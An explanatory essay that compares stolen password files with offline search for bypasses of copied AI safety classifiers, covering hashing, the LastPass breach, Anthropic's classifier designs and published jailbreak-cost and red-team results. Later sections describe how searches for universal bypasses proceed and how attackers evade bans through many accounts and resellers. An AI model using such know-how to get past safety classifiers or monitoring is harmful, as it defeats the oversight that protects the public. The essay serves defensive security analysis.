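# Offline search against a copied safety classifier: how far the comparison with stolen password files holds

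## What do a password file and a safety classifier have in common?

A website usually checks passwords against a file of scrambled passwords on the company's servers. A thief can guess a password in two ways. They can type guesses into the login page, where the site counts wrong guesses and soon locks the account. Or they can steal a copy of the file and test guesses on their own computers, where the site can't count them or lock the account.

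Companies that run AI chatbots now use a component with a similar job, called a safety classifier. This model scores users' requests and the chatbot's answers for harm, and triggers a block when the score is too high. Anyone looking for a harmful request that gets through must ordinarily send their attempts to the company's own service, which can record the failures and close the account. If they obtain a private copy of the classifier, is that the same kind of loss as a stolen password file?

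A login check and a safety classifier both take what a stranger submits and either accept or reject it. Both are verifiers, a term from login security. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a verifier as an entity that confirms who someone is by checking that they hold the right password, device or other means of proof. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the verifier must also limit failed attempts. The comparison with classifiers needs separate names for these two tasks, so "verifier" here means only the component that checks a submission and accepts or rejects it.

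### One login

A bank that follows the NIST requirements does not store its customers' passwords. It stores a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function. "One-way" means that it is infeasible to compute an input that produces a given output, so someone who reads the hash can only guess a password, hash the guess and see whether the result matches.

Before hashing a password, the bank also mixes in a salt, a value that it stores beside the hash and need not keep secret. Each account should have its own salt, so that two customers with the same password have different hashes and a thief cannot reuse the work done on one hash against the other.

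The bank's server looks up the salt and the hash for that user name, runs the typed password and the salt through the same function, and compares the result with the hash on file. If they match, the server logs the customer in; otherwise, the page shows an error. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, written for web developers by a non-profit security foundation, recommends showing the same message for a wrong password, an unknown user name and a locked account, because a guesser could use a more specific message to learn which accounts exist. A password with one wrong letter fails in the same way as a wild guess, whereas a classifier gives a graded score.

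The failed login also adds one to a count that the customer does not see. OWASP advises developers to keep this count per account rather than per internet address, since an attacker can spread guesses over many addresses. Two protections use such counts. A rate limit caps how many attempts a service accepts from one account or source in a given time. A lockout suspends an account after too many failed attempts, and whoever sets it up has to choose how many failures trigger it, over what period, and how long it lasts. If the lockout is too strict, anyone can shut a customer out of their account by entering wrong passwords under their user name.

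In online guessing, an attacker tests guesses through the live login page, under these limits, while in offline guessing the attacker tests them against a copy of the stored hashes on hardware they control. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* warns that a password must be orders of magnitude more complex to withstand offline guessing. Offline guessing is one case of offline search, which means trying inputs against a private copy of any verifier.

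### One chatbot request

AI developers run safety classifiers because a model that can explain a chemistry assignment may also be able to help with a chemical weapon. Under one example rule in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's Claude models should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic wrote rules like this in ordinary language, used them to generate artificial training examples, and trained its classifiers on those examples.

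Suppose a student asks Claude why a certain reaction gives off heat. Claude is the guarded model here, meaning the AI model whose requests and answers a safety classifier screens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every exchange first passes through a classifier that needs very little compute. This classifier takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while processing the text, adds them up with learned weights, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. The student's question should get a low score, so Claude begins to answer.

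The screening continues while the model writes, because an answer can turn out to be harmful even when the request looked innocent. The earlier design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the guarded model's input and another for its output. The newer system scores the answer together with the request, because some answers are only recognisable as harmful when read with the question.

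If the first classifier's score is high, the system passes the student's exchange to a second stage that is more accurate but takes more compute. This stage combines the same internal numbers with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system blocks the exchange only if the second stage also gives it a high score.

The response the student would then see depends on the product. In the chat application, Anthropic switches the conversation to another model when a classifier flags a message, or pauses it if the user has turned switching off. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers using the company's programming interface get a normal response that is marked as a refusal and names the policy area. This reveals much more than OWASP recommends for a login page.

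A classifier blocks an exchange when its score is above a set threshold. In a system with several stages, each stage has its own threshold, and crossing an early one leads only to a closer check. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the classifier will misjudge some exchanges. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as homework questions.

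A password check has no adjustable threshold, but other login checks do. Two readings of the same finger always differ slightly, so a fingerprint reader needs a threshold for how closely they must match, and it will sometimes reject the owner or accept a stranger. NIST observes that designers usually set the threshold to keep strangers out, because a rejected owner can try again or log in another way.

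In a two-stage version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the first classifier, which uses less computing, so that it would flag the vast majority of the attacks that the company's own testers had collected. They set the threshold of the second so that on its own it would flag a chosen small share of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, most of them harmless. The first classifier can flag more readily because a false alarm there leads to some extra computing, not a refusal. Developers may also choose to err toward blocking at the final stage. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers as having a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless content that they block anyway.

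The student's question has also met another safeguard, inside Claude itself. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model trained this way, called a refusal model, can decline without a separate classifier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, puts this training in a different category from classifiers, which it counts as a means of detection. To a user, the two can look the same. Both return the same marker, so Anthropic's guidance for developers explains that a block by a classifier is distinct from the model itself declining.

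The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* treats both classifiers and refusal-trained models as refusal systems and as targets for the institute's test attacks. The difference between them matters for offline search. A refusal-trained model accepts and rejects, as a verifier does, but the same network also writes the answers, so a thief would have to take the whole model to get the verifier. A classifier can be a separate and much smaller file.

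A bypass, which AI researchers more often call a "jailbreak", is an input that gets past a safeguard meant to stop it. A bypass of a classifier is a false negative that somebody searched for, and it corresponds to the correct guess in the password case. Some bypasses work for a single request. Cunningham and colleagues single out universal bypasses, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, as particularly concerning.

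### The check and the service around it

If someone enters the same wrong password on a bank's login page five times, the comparison gives the same result each time, but the count of attempts goes up. The verifier's answer depends on the submission and on what the verifier was built from, which is a salt and a hash for a password check and learned weights for a safety classifier. The service around the verifier holds the accounts, counts the attempts, writes the logs, raises alarms and can lock someone out.

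The chatbot request divides in the same way. The classifier scores an exchange, while the service keeps track of how often the account has set off the classifier during the past month and decides what to do if it keeps happening. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly separates the two. Real-time safeguards may block an output, but running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. Separately, a Safeguards Team monitors how people use the products, and if it suspects a violation, the company may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

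The service therefore needs more than a score to decide on a ban. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated policy violations, among other reasons, and it bases warnings to API customers on the level of violating behaviour across the whole account. No single exchange contains that information. A student who triggers the biology classifier once and a person who triggers it all week with slightly varied requests may get the same score every time, and only the service has the records to tell them apart.

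The service also makes mistakes separate from the verifier's. A lockout can hit a customer whose account someone else was targeting, and Anthropic runs an appeals process for people who think it has banned them wrongly. Alarms are also part of the service. OWASP wants sites to log and review every failed login and every lockout, and a person or another program does that review after the verifier has finished. Some controls apply before the verifier runs. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification and tiered access, which govern who may use a model and which of its capabilities they can reach, as a category separate from detection.

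The verifier and the service have different functions, even when they run on the same device. Some login devices check a PIN locally, and NIST describes two ways to limit guessing on them. The device can count wrong entries itself, or it can respond to a wrong PIN by producing an invalid code, which the remote service rejects and counts. In the first case, the check and the counter share one piece of hardware, but someone who extracted only the data needed for the comparison would not get the counter.

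A thief with a stolen password file is in the same position. The file contains the salts and hashes, which are enough to test a guess if the site has added no further secret. Nothing counts the thief's failed guesses, and no one is reading a log of them. A safety classifier's weights are also a file, and anyone who copies them can compute scores on another machine. The copy does not include the company's account records, alarms or power to ban users.

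## How does a stolen password file defeat login limits?

Suppose a thief copies the password file of an online shop. Each line holds a user name, a salt and a hash. NIST also advises sites to record the hashing function and its settings beside each hash, so that they can move to a newer function later, and the thief can read this record too.

The thief wants to know whether a customer called Dana chose the password "sunshine". A program on the thief's computer hashes the word with Dana's salt and compares the result with Dana's hash, just as the shop's server would at login. The calculation gives the same answer on any machine. If the results differ, the program moves on to the next word.

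The shop's server takes no part in this guessing, so it has no failed logins to count and doesn't lock Dana's account or raise an alarm. When a guess matches, the thief enters the right password once, and the shop records a successful login. The shop may still notice an unfamiliar device or ask for a code from Dana's phone, since neither check depends on counting wrong guesses.

The shop has one other chance to raise an alarm, when the thief copies the file. But then it has to catch a single event on its own systems instead of a long run of failed logins.

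### Designing for a thief who has the file

Engineers were planning for this kind of theft by the 1970s. In *Password Security* (1979), Morris and Thompson of Bell Laboratories described how they had redesigned the login system of UNIX, the laboratory's operating system.

Early UNIX kept the actual passwords in a protected file. Morris had seen such protection fail in the early 1960s while using a shared computer at MIT. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the login greeting. A software error swapped the two files, and for a time everyone who logged in saw the whole list of passwords. Anyone who got hold of a backup tape could also read the passwords on it.

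UNIX therefore switched to storing only the output of a one-way function, an idea Morris and Thompson credited to a 1968 book on shared computers. They wanted a system that would stay secure even if anyone could read the password file and the program that checked passwords. To test their first version, they assumed an attacker had both, along with a powerful computer, and worked out how fast the attacker could guess.

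A PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, could test about 800 guesses a second. It could try a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes and every string of five lower-case letters in about four hours. Morris and Thompson also collected 3,289 passwords that people had chosen without restrictions. Of these, 86 percent were at most four characters long, consisted of five or six plain letters, or appeared in a dictionary or a list of names.

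Their figures also show that returns fall quickly as a search widens. A dictionary search alone found about a third of the passwords, or roughly one for every 230 guesses. Another 605 passwords were strings of six lower-case letters, but there are 309 million such strings, so searching all of them finds about one password for every half a million guesses. Someone guessing through a login page faces the same falling returns but can make far fewer guesses.

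Morris and Thompson responded by making the function slower. They chose DES, a US government encryption standard that ran slowly in software, and applied it 25 times to each password. A user waited about half a second at login. If an attacker's program also took half a second per guess, the five-minute dictionary run would take about 35 hours.

Attackers can buy faster hardware, though. Chips built to run DES were already on sale, and Morris and Thompson estimated that one would speed up guessing a thousandfold. They altered the function slightly so that the standard chips could not compute it. An attacker could still have had a special chip made, but it would have been very expensive. NIST now tells sites to make each hash take as much computation as they can without slowing down their own service too much, and to increase that amount as computers get faster.

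Slow hashing does little for someone whose password is "password", because an attacker will try that among the first few guesses, and a half-second delay on each adds only a few seconds.

Salts keep a thief from reusing work across accounts. Without them, a thief could hash a dictionary in advance and then look up newly stolen hashes in milliseconds. UNIX randomly gave each password one of 4,096 salts. A dictionary prepared in advance would need 4,096 hashes of every word, and testing one word against a large file took up to 4,096 times as much work.

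That number is small by today's standards. On a site with a million customers, about 244 would share each salt. NIST requires salts of at least 32 bits, which allows more than four billion values, so very few customers would share one.

A salt doesn't make any single password harder to guess, as Morris and Thompson pointed out. Dana's salt is in the stolen file, so a thief who wants only Dana's password does the same amount of work as without a salt. Slow hashing does protect Dana, because it makes every guess against every account take longer.

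Morris and Thompson also recommended keeping a record of all failed logins, and thought it worth some effort to hide even the hashed passwords. The record helps against someone guessing at the login page. Once a thief has the file, only the salts, the slow function and the customers' choice of passwords limit the search.

### A million guesses or a hundred trillion

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimated that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it can survive a million guesses (10^6). It has to survive about a hundred trillion (10^14) to be probably safe from offline guessing.

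These estimates rest on how many guesses an attacker could make in about four months, or 10 million seconds. At one guess a second, someone at the login page could make about 10^7 guesses against one account if the site never stopped them. Few sites have a reason to allow that many. In a later article, *Pushing on String*, the same three researchers estimated that a person who has really forgotten a password is unlikely to try more than a dozen or so guesses, so even a threshold of a million assumes a very lax site.

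Offline, the thief's hardware limits the number of guesses. The 2014 estimate assumes graphics processors, which can do many simple calculations at once, each computing 10 billion hashes a second. One processor working on one account for four months could test about 10^17 guesses. A thief attacking many salted accounts has to divide the work among them. With 1,000 processors and a million accounts, the thief could make about 10^14 guesses per account in the same time, which is the basis for the offline threshold.

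Slow hashing divides these totals by the number of times the site applies the hash function to each password. If the site applies it ten times, the thief can test a tenth as many guesses, and 100,000 repetitions reduce 10^17 guesses to 10^12.

| Attack | Guesses per second on each account | Guesses on each account in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Login page with no lockout | 1 | 10^7 |
| One processor, one account, fast hash | 10^10 | 10^17 |
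| One processor, one account, 100,000 repetitions | 10^5 | 10^12 |
| 1,000 processors, a million accounts, fast hash | 10^7 | 10^14 |

The thresholds are rough. *Pushing on String* restates the researchers' assumptions with each processor making one billion guesses a second, which would lower the offline figure to 10^13. This tenfold reduction makes little difference because the gap between the thresholds is eight orders of magnitude.

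The hardware speeds in the table are from 2014. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that powerful systems can attempt millions of guesses per second against password vaults stolen from the company LastPass in 2022. It did not specify the hardware. LastPass's default setting at the time of the theft repeated the hash function 100,100 times. If the reported speed applies to vaults with that setting, even one million guesses a second would require about 100 billion repetitions a second, ten times the speed assumed for one processor in the 2014 estimate.

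There are about 12 million strings of five lower-case letters, so a customer who picks one at random has a password that can withstand a million guesses at the login page. Withstanding 10^14 guesses takes ten random letters. If the customer goes from five letters to eight, the password is harder to remember but still falls to the offline attack in the last row of the table, and five letters were already enough against online guessing. Florêncio and colleagues call this extra effort wasted.

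Few people choose random strings anyway. *Pushing on String* cites a study of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University, where passwords needed at least eight characters, including capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols. Within 10^14 guesses, 48 percent of them were found. The same number of guesses would find about 1.5 percent of random strings of eight printable characters. Another study it cites compared eight sets of password rules, and under each set, the passwords to at least a tenth of the accounts were found within 10^11 guesses.

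The three researchers argue that an attacker who controls about 10 percent of the accounts in a company or government network can already reach nearly everything that passwords protect. The strongest passwords on the network then add little security, because the attacker got in through the weakest ones.

### What NIST requires

Login limits can keep attackers far below a million guesses. NIST's July 2025 requirements allow at most 100 failed attempts in a row on an account. After that, the site must disable the password, and the customer has to set up a new way to log in. Sites may choose a lower limit.

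The count covers consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that sites disregard earlier failures once the customer logs in successfully. If the customer logs in every day, an attacker who always stops at 99 failures could therefore make about 12,000 guesses in four months, which is still only about one percent of the online threshold.

The limit also affects which passwords a site needs to forbid. NIST requires sites to reject passwords on a list of common or previously stolen ones. The list should be long enough to cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer.

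NIST has separate storage requirements in case someone steals the file. Sites must salt every password and hash it with a function designed to make each guess take a lot of computation. NIST also recommends a further hashing or encryption step with a secret key that the site keeps apart from the file. Passwords must be at least 15 characters long if they are all a customer needs to log in, and at least eight if the site also asks for something else, such as a code from a phone.

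### When a theft leads to guessing

Offline guessing is the usual reason given for making people choose very strong passwords, but Florêncio and colleagues found that it matters less often than most people think. It matters only when someone steals the password file, the site doesn't notice the theft, and the file is properly salted and hashed. Only two of the eight breaches they listed met all three conditions.

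A strong password can withstand the theft of a password file only if the site stored it well. If the site stores passwords as plain text, or encrypts them and the thief also obtains the key, the thief can read every password, however strong. If the site hashes passwords without salts, the thief can look many of them up in precomputed tables. Only salted hashes force the thief to guess separately for each account.

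The theft has to go unnoticed, because a site that learns of it can make every customer choose a new password. The thief may still work out the old passwords, but they no longer open accounts on that site. They may open accounts on other sites where customers used the same password.

NIST requires sites to force a password change when there is evidence of a compromise, but forbids them from requiring changes on a regular schedule. Morris and Thompson had already described how much work it took to change everyone's password at once. They were more worried that administrators would very likely never notice that the file had leaked.

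Even an administrator who notices strange activity may not know whether resetting passwords will help. *Pushing on String* describes an administrator who suspects that attackers control some accounts but cannot tell how they got the passwords. If the attackers guessed the passwords, new ones will shut them out, at least for a while. If they have installed software that records what employees type, they will soon have the new passwords too.

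### The LastPass vaults

LastPass customers keep their passwords for other websites in an encrypted file called a vault, which opens with a single master password. In 2022 hackers copied a backup of these vaults. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, later fined the company £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how the vaults worked and how the hackers took them.

A customer's device turned the master password into an encryption key by hashing it 100,100 times by default, with the user name as the salt. LastPass never received the master password or the key, so it could not open the vaults. But anyone with a copy of a vault could guess a master password, compute the key and see whether it opened the vault, without ever logging in to LastPass.

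The hackers got in through a senior engineer's home computer, where they installed software that recorded the engineer's master password as it was typed. Between 19 August and 22 September 2022 they copied the backup, which included the vaults of 1.2 million people in the UK. Amazon's cloud service, which held the backup, raised an alert about unusual activity on 15 October. The alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at a sister company, and it was unclear who should deal with it. LastPass's security team learned of the alert only on 2 November.

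On 22 December, LastPass told its customers that someone had copied their vaults. By then, the hackers could have been working on the first copies for about four months, as long as the attack that Florêncio and colleagues assumed in their estimates. LastPass said that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" for customers who used its default settings, and recommended no action to them. It suggested that other customers consider changing their stored passwords.

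LastPass had raised its default number of repetitions several times, but according to KrebsOnSecurity, researchers found strong indications that it had never moved many older customers to the newer settings. The default is now 600,000 repetitions, but this does not protect the copies that the hackers took in 2022.

Changing the master password did not help with those copies either, because they still opened with the old one. Customers had to change every password inside the vault. Those who had stored the secret keys to their cryptocurrency there had to move the money to new accounts with new keys. Discovering the theft therefore did not let these customers end the danger with a password reset, as a website can.

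Two security researchers, Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan, worked with dozens of people who had lost large sums in cryptocurrency. KrebsOnSecurity reported that all of them had at some point stored their secret keys in LastPass before the breaches. None showed the usual signs of this kind of theft, such as a hacked email account or phone. Many had fairly simple master passwords and were among LastPass's earliest customers, who were more likely to have low repetition counts.

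US investigators reached a similar conclusion about a much larger theft, in which someone stole around $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) covers about $24 million that agents recovered. A colleague of the victim had stored the keys in an online password manager, which the complaint does not name but KrebsOnSecurity identified as LastPass. A preliminary analysis of the devices with access to the account found no sign of a break-in, and the agents concluded that the people who attacked the password manager had also stolen the cryptocurrency.

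The thefts seem to have continued more than two years after hackers copied the vaults. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites an investigator known as ZachXBT, who found that the hackers took another $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024.

LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity in March 2025 that law enforcement had not made it aware of any conclusive evidence connecting the thefts to its breach. When the ICO (2025) announced the fine that December, it said it had found no evidence that the hacker could decrypt customers' passwords, and credited LastPass's encryption. The ICO had also not considered the copying of the encrypted vaults when judging how serious the company's failings were.

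The American case is circumstantial. The agents relied on the lack of signs of any other kind of break-in, what they had learned from the FBI about other victims, and the similarity between the thefts. The victim's colleague also described the master password as long and unique, which fits poorly with guessing. A long password can still be predictable, but a random one of 15 characters, for example, would have taken far too long to guess at the speeds above. The pattern that Bax and Monahan found among smaller victims is better evidence, since a thief with copied vaults would look for weak master passwords and low repetition counts.

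The ICO's finding does little to weaken that evidence. The hackers would have guessed passwords on their own computers, so LastPass would have had no record of any guess, successful or not.

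## How do rate limits and bans protect a live safety classifier?

Rate limits and bans can stop a search for a bypass only if the search takes more attempts than they allow. Anthropic's published tests of two generations of its classifiers give some idea of how many attempts a search takes.

### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. According to Anthropic, attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who could break the system. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), people spent over 3,700 hours red-teaming it (attacking it with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and produced one fully successful attack.

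The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of computing. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, or about one in 260.

Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in January 2026. Its first stage, the quick classifier in the chemistry student's example, is an activation probe, which takes the guarded model's internal numbers, or activations, as input. The probe computes a raw score for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word should not trigger it. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a raw score z into a probability.

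The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the guarded model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model acting as a classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

In the second stage, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and the separate classifier, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −3, the combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

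In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging them without affecting the answers. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how hard each design was to break by having testers seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

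| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Extra computing, relative to the 2025 design | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal bypass that worked on all eight questions.

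The table gives stronger evidence that the probe saves money than that it makes the system harder to break. At its bypass rate, the two-stage system without a probe would average 1.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one with the probe is unsurprising even if the probe added no protection. The new design also doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals since 2025, because the rebuilt version of the old design flagged only 0.073 percent of real requests, compared with 0.38 percent for the original.

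These tests may also understate what skilled attackers can do. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal bypasses of the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that cover more subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal bypasses altogether is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can notice the search and step in before anyone uses the bypass widely.

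### What each side can see

An outsider usually learns only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. Anthropic tells Fable 5's users when a classifier blocks a request, but it does not show them the score. An attempt that scored just above the threshold therefore looks the same as one that scored far above it. Hiding the score makes the classifier look from outside like a password check, which shows only whether a guess was right.

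The company sees the classifier's score, the full exchange and the account it came from. For Fable 5 and other models of similar or greater ability, Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It does this partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, which would be hard to recognise if it discarded each exchange after judging it.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signs that an operator can look for in such records. One is a run of near-duplicates of refused requests. An honest user may rephrase a blocked question once or twice, but a long series of close variants strongly suggests a search for a bypass. Another is a session that shifts abruptly from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

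### The cost of a search without bans

The number of attempts a bypass takes varies widely between companies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, compared four models in July 2026: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The group prepared 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program put together 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

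The group tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request was too expensive, so each attack began with eight requests per area. The group tried an attack on 24 more if it worked on at least half of those eight, and on all 72 if it again worked on at least half. An attack counted as a universal bypass if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

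Automated graders judged the answers. When people checked 600 of these judgements, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. The true number of bypasses is therefore probably higher than reported.

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
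|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The lowest estimate for any single area was $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, but the range from $24 to over $14,000 mixes two calculations. The $24 is the group's total spending in that area divided by the number of bypasses it found. An attacker needs only one bypass, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. A second calculation that accounts for both points gives a cost of $206.

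The higher figure comes from this second calculation. Timm and colleagues had no successes to average, so they could only estimate a minimum. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is below about three in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. They used similar reasoning to get a minimum of $14,200. Compared on the same basis, finding a cyber bypass still cost about 70 times as much for the two stronger models as for Grok 4.5.

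FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the results by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a bypass that is universal in at least one area, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They cover only attacks prepared in advance, not methods that adjust to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the zeros for Claude and GPT do not show that those models are secure. The graders checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

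Timm and colleagues estimate the cost roughly by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of attacks tried and the number of attempts per attack. This calculation omits bans, where a company closes the attacker's account partway through, and that is its most important omission for the comparison with passwords.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal bypasses of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries and of OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000. The search used accounts exempt from bans, and the institute expects that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. It doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such searches, because a classifier judges one interaction at a time. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions,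 and gives bans for repeated flags as an example.

### Closing accounts

A cap on requests can slow a long search. At one request a second, 660,000 queries take less than eight days, while at one a minute they take about 15 months. But AI companies sell their models to businesses that may need thousands of answers an hour, so a cap of one a minute would not work for them. A website can be much stricter about failed logins, because honest customers make few of them. A cap that counts only blocked requests is closer to what a login page does.

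Websites and AI companies still count failed attempts against different accounts. A website counts them against the account under attack, so someone guessing Dana's password uses up Dana's 100 attempts, whichever computer they guess from. An AI company has no such account to lock, so it counts blocked requests against the account that sent them. If it closes that account, the attacker can open another and start again from zero.

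Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, considers bans weak because people can get around them. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said that Anthropic does not allow accounts from China, yet everyone Gleave knows there has one. Resellers make it cheap to replace a closed account.

Identity checks can make it harder to replace a banned account, since a person can open many email accounts but usually has only one or two passports. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, in a few situations, such as when a user wants access to certain capabilities. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* reports that from July 2026 the company could also ask for ID when the owner of a flagged account appeals. Most users can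 therefore open an account without showing ID.

Gleave would prefer a minimum deposit, which raises the price of each new account without requiring customers to identify themselves. Suppose each new account requires a $20 deposit, which the owner loses if the company closes the account, and the company closes accounts after 20 blocked requests. Each blocked request then costs the attacker an extra dollar. A search that triggers 100,000 blocks would use up 5,000 accounts and $100,000. If the company spots the attacker sooner, each account lasts for fewer attempts and the cost rises further.

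### Harmless users who get flagged

The company cannot ban users after just a few blocks, because classifiers sometimes block harmless requests too. If a developer's app sends a million harmless requests a month and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of them, the account collects 500 blocks a month. Someone searching for a bypass by hand might collect fewer. The share of an account's requests that the classifier blocks is therefore more informative than the number of blocks, although even a high share can have an innocent explanation.

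A rule that bans people for repeated blocks can also catch harmless users if the classifier blocks too much. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as a safety margin while it improved the classifier. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the classifier treated this as a biology question, and a less capable model answered it. At the time, a biology teacher could have set off the classifier repeatedly without asking anything dangerous, and such a rule would have banned the teacher along with real attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions that went to another model by about 85 percent.

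Across all subjects, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions in the weeks around its launch. The classifiers in the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at first, but Anthropic says they still block some harmless requests as a precaution.

Anthropic's figures on appeals give some idea of how often it bans the wrong accounts. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026).

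These totals include every kind of violation, so they cannot be used to count the bans that began with a classifier. Anthropic, for example, also bans people for opening accounts in countries it does not serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Tens of thousands of people lost their accounts by mistake within six months, according to the same figures, and others may have accepted a mistaken ban without appealing.

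### Patterns across many accounts

An attacker with many accounts can keep each one below the level of activity that would lead to a ban. Anthropic met this problem when three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could also reach.

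The companies bought access through resellers, who opened a new account whenever Anthropic closed one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Many of the requests looked harmless on their own, such as a typical prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic noticed that variations of such prompts were arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some of these accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic combined these clues with IP addresses and other technical data to trace the accounts to the three companies.

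These companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities and did not need to get past its safety classifiers. A search for a bypass should be easier to notice in one way, because many of its attempts trigger the classifier and get flagged. But it can also be much smaller. UK AISI's two searches each took fewer than a million queries, while MiniMax alone made over 13 million exchanges in a campaign that Anthropic caught while it was still under way.

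Batch-level monitoring can detect a pattern only after several interactions, so it cannot replace a classifier that blocks a dangerous answer immediately. Anthropic uses both, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Batch-level monitoring also requires storing customers' conversations, which some businesses may not want. Anthropic says it records every time an employee looks at the stored data and deletes nearly all of the data after 30 days.

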